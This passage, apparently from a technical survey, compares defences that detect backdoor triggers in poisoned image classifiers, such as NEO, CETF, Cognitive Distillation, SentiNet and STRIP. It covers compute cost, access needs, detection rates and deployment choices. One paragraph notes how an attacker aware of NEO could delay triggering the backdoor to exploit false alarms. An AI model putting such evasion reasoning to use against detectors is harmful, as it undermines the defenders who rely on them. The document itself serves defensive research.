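| Traffic signs | 6,863 s (13.7 s) | 20,284 s (40.6 s) | 33,060 s (66.1 s) |
| Faces | 2,727 s (5.5 s) | 6,391 s (12.8 s) | 9,981 s (20.0 s) |
| Digits | 2.20 s (4.4 ms) | 91.7 s (183 ms) | 141 s (282 ms) |

The 4.4 ms result is the fastest of the nine and comes from the smallest images. The time rises along each row because NEO runs its full search on every image until it finds a trigger. Moving the first trigger from 10% to 80% of the way through the images adds 350 images to search. Based on the extra time, a full search took about 74 seconds per traffic-sign image, 21 seconds per face and 0.4 seconds per digit.

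Even for digits, 4.4 ms looks too low. At 0.4 seconds each, the 50 or so digits up to the first trigger should have taken about 20 seconds, not 2.2. A separate test in which all 500 digits carried the trigger, so that NEO could find it in the first one, took 2.26 seconds. The search in the 2.20-second run probably also ended almost immediately, either because the trigger came earlier than intended or because of a false alarm.

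The same separate test also gave a favourable average time overhead of 29.3%. Faces took 232 seconds without NEO and 302 seconds with it. But classifying a second, covered copy of each image should roughly double the network's work, so much of the measured time must have gone to something else, such as loading images. The figure may also leave out the transplant tests, since those took about 500 seconds for faces in the mixed streams. NEO used a modest 49 to 169 MiB of extra memory.

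Each traffic-sign image takes 74 seconds, about 180 times as long as 400 passes would take at 1,000 images a second. The traffic-sign network is a detector that processes whole road scenes, so each pass is slow. The pseudocode also recomputes the dominant colour before each of the 400 placements, although the image hasn't changed. If the software does the same, computing the colour once would save time without reducing accuracy. Testing each candidate position as soon as it is found, instead of after all 400 placements, would also let the search stop early on a triggered image.

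Udeshi and colleagues argue that the long search won't matter much in practice, because an attacker will want to use the backdoor as soon as possible. But an attacker who knows about NEO has a reason to wait. Until the first attack, the defender must run a full search on every clean image, and any of those searches could cause a false alarm that locks in the wrong trigger position.

The run times from Zhou and colleagues are for repairing the network, not for searching an image. On NVIDIA RTX 3090 cards, retraining on the extracted trigger took 0.19 seconds per epoch for the traffic-sign network and 2.5 seconds for the face network with the flag trigger. Three epochs were enough, so the repairs took about 0.6 and 7.5 seconds. A faster variant, which updates only the running averages in the batch normalisation layers, took 0.05 and 1.8 seconds per epoch and didn't need labelled images.

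These repairs make CETF's running time easier to accept. A defender who can change the network could remove the backdoor with 44 seconds of searching and eight seconds of repair, and would then not have to search later images for that trigger.

### What each method needs and returns

Besides the split between query access and full access, Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only the model. For per-input search, it also matters whether a query returns only the predicted label or the scores for every class.

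| Method | Needed from the network | Other needs | Verdict | Location | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | Predicted class | Clean images sorted by class | Yes | Square | Yes |
| CETF | Predicted class, and gradients for the starting region | Ten clean images | Yes | Rectangle | No |
| Cognitive Distillation | Logits or deep features, and gradients | Clean images for the threshold | Yes | Pixel mask, useful mainly for patches | No |
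| SentiNet | Class scores and gradients | Clean images | Yes | Region from the heat map | No |
| Februus | Gradients | A trained generative network | No | Region from the heat map | Yes |
| BDMAE | Predicted class | A pretrained autoencoder | No | Grid cells | Yes |
| TRIM | Predicted class | A segmentation network | Yes | Segmented piece | Yes |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. CETF already covers each rectangle and reads the new prediction, so it could return that prediction as a corrected label when there is only one trigger. It also doesn't need gradients, except perhaps on small images.

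Cognitive Distillation's need for gradients is harder to avoid. A defender with query access could estimate a gradient by changing one mask value at a time and comparing the outputs. On a 32 × 32 image, that takes 1,025 passes per step, or about 102,500 for 100 steps, which is more than twice CETF's maximum. A 224 × 224 image would take about 49 times as many passes.

### Accuracy

None of the papers on NEO, CETF and Cognitive Distillation uses SentiNet as a baseline. Udeshi and colleagues compare NEO with Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, which change the network. Huang and colleagues group SentiNet with Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning as methods for recovering and removing triggers, and say that newer attacks can evade such methods. SentiNet would have been a natural baseline for Cognitive Distillation, their own method, because it examines one image at a time.

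SentiNet and NEO were both tested on the poisoned traffic-sign detector from *BadNets*, which is the closest they come to a shared test. SentiNet flagged 85% of the signs with the trigger and 13.1% of the clean ones, while NEO flagged 76% and 1.8%. But SentiNet's 85% excludes signs on which the trigger failed, and NEO's 76% includes them. If the yellow-square trigger fooled the detector on 84% of NEO's 50 signs with the trigger, as it did in the larger test on stop signs, it worked on about 42 of them, and NEO confirmed 38 of those, or 90%.

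With so few signs, 85% and 90% are too close to rank the methods. The gap in false alarms is too large to be chance, but SentiNet examined every clean sign in full, while NEO checked most of them only at its stored position.

CETF did better than Februus on all three of Zhou and colleagues' networks, which supports searching for the region's boundary instead of relying on a heat-map threshold. These results are weaker evidence against SentiNet, because its transplant test can succeed even with a roughly outlined region.

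CETF and Cognitive Distillation were both compared with STRIP, the blending test, which takes less computation than either. On German traffic signs with a patch trigger, STRIP left 55% of attacks working in the CETF paper, while CETF stopped them all. In the Cognitive Distillation paper, STRIP had an AUROC of about 60%, while CD-L reached 99%. The triggers and networks differed, so these results don't show which of the two methods is better, but both handled a case where STRIP did badly.

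Huang and colleagues also give detection rates at a fixed threshold, which are closer to what a defender would experience than AUROC is. Each detector's threshold was one standard deviation from its average score on clean images. The table averages the results over the five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | CD-L, triggered flagged | CD-L, clean flagged | STRIP, triggered flagged | STRIP, clean flagged |
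|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 87.7% | 14.2% | 97.2% | 9.4% |
| Trojan patch | 93.8% | 14.3% | 82.2% | 9.9% |
| Input-Aware | 95.1% | 14.4% | 78.7% | 9.3% |
| Blended cartoon | 85.0% | 14.7% | 62.0% | 11.7% |
| SIG sine wave | 80.7% | 13.6% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
| Nashville filter | 94.6% | 14.8% | 10.3% | 14.0% |

STRIP is better on the BadNets patch by both measures. On the Nashville filter, it does worse than chance, flagging a smaller share of triggered images than of clean ones. CD-L also has some failures that its averages don't show. It caught only 38% of the blended images on GoogLeNet and 39% of the SIG images on VGG-16. In the same tests, activation clustering flagged at least 35% of clean images and Spectral Signatures at least 62%, so neither is usable on live traffic at this threshold.

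CD-L's false positive rate of about 14% is close to SentiNet's 13.1% on traffic signs, and its 87.7% on the BadNets patch is close to SentiNet's 85%. These similar figures don't show that the two methods perform equally well, because CD-L's come from five classifiers of tiny photographs and SentiNet's come from a detector working on road scenes.

The later tests described in earlier sections don't settle the ranking either, because none compared SentiNet with a search-based detector on the same images. The people who ran them were also proposing a rival defence or a new attack, so they had little reason to tune the older method carefully.

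Abbasi and colleagues identify the lack of standardised benchmarks across vision tasks as one of the field's gaps. They recommend that defenders report detection and false positive rates, added computation and delay, and any loss of accuracy on clean images. A fair comparison of search-based and saliency-based detection would measure all of these on the same poisoned networks, with every detector set to the same false positive rate on clean images.

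The tests also leave out models like CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions and have no fixed list of classes. NEO and CETF look for a change of class, so a defender would first have to supply captions to act as classes. CD-F could run directly on the encoder, which turns a picture into features, because it only has to reproduce those features. But CD-F was less accurate than CD-L on ordinary classifiers, and its masks could be large even for triggered pictures because an encoder's features describe much more than one object.

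### Choosing by situation

NEO is the natural choice for a defender who has only query access and some clean images of each class. For small triggers in a 32 × 32 image, the regular grid described earlier cuts NEO's search from 400 passes to 36, and the defender could run it on known clean images first to see how many false alarms to expect. A defender without clean images could use BDMAE on small pictures, but its repainting lowers accuracy too much on larger photographs.

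If a sticker always appears in the same place, for example because the system crops and aligns every face, NEO needs by far the least computation after its first detection. A person should look at the extracted patch before the system stores the position, in case the detection is a false alarm. A defender who can also change the network should use the patch to retrain it. However, the patch NEO extracts includes background, and Zhou and colleagues tested this repair only with CETF's tighter rectangles.

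A defender cannot rely on a stored trigger position when the sticker moves between images. CETF had the best results on randomly placed triggers, and it can process saved images overnight and supply the patch for a repair, but it is too slow for a car approaching a road sign. SentiNet is a reasonable choice for the car if the defender has access to the model's gradients, because it computes a new heat map for each image. It takes 0.2 seconds per region, which is still slow for driving, but the car could check each sign once instead of in every video frame.

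When the defender doesn't know the trigger type, Cognitive Distillation is the best supported choice, because it worked on patches, overlays, warps and style changes. Adding STRIP would help on networks where Cognitive Distillation performs poorly on plain patches, such as PreActivationResNet-101, where STRIP detected every BadNets image. Flagging an image when either method detects a trigger would raise the false alarm rate to as much as 24%, so the combination is better suited to cleaning a dataset by hand than to filtering images automatically.

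A service that classifies 100 images a second would need about 30 of the cards assumed above to run Cognitive Distillation on every image, and at least 480 to run CETF. Running Cognitive Distillation on a random 1% of images would take about a third of one card. If an attacker sent 300 triggered images, there would be a 95% chance that the service checked at least one, but a single triggered image would almost always go unchecked.

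Checking 1% still means 86,400 images a day, and a false positive rate of 14% would produce about 12,000 false alarms. Testing each alarm by transplanting the suspected region onto 100 clean images would take about 20 minutes of computing a day. The number of alarms this test clears depends on the network, as NEO's results on faces and traffic signs showed. The service should therefore measure that number on its own clean images before assigning reviewers to the remaining alarms.
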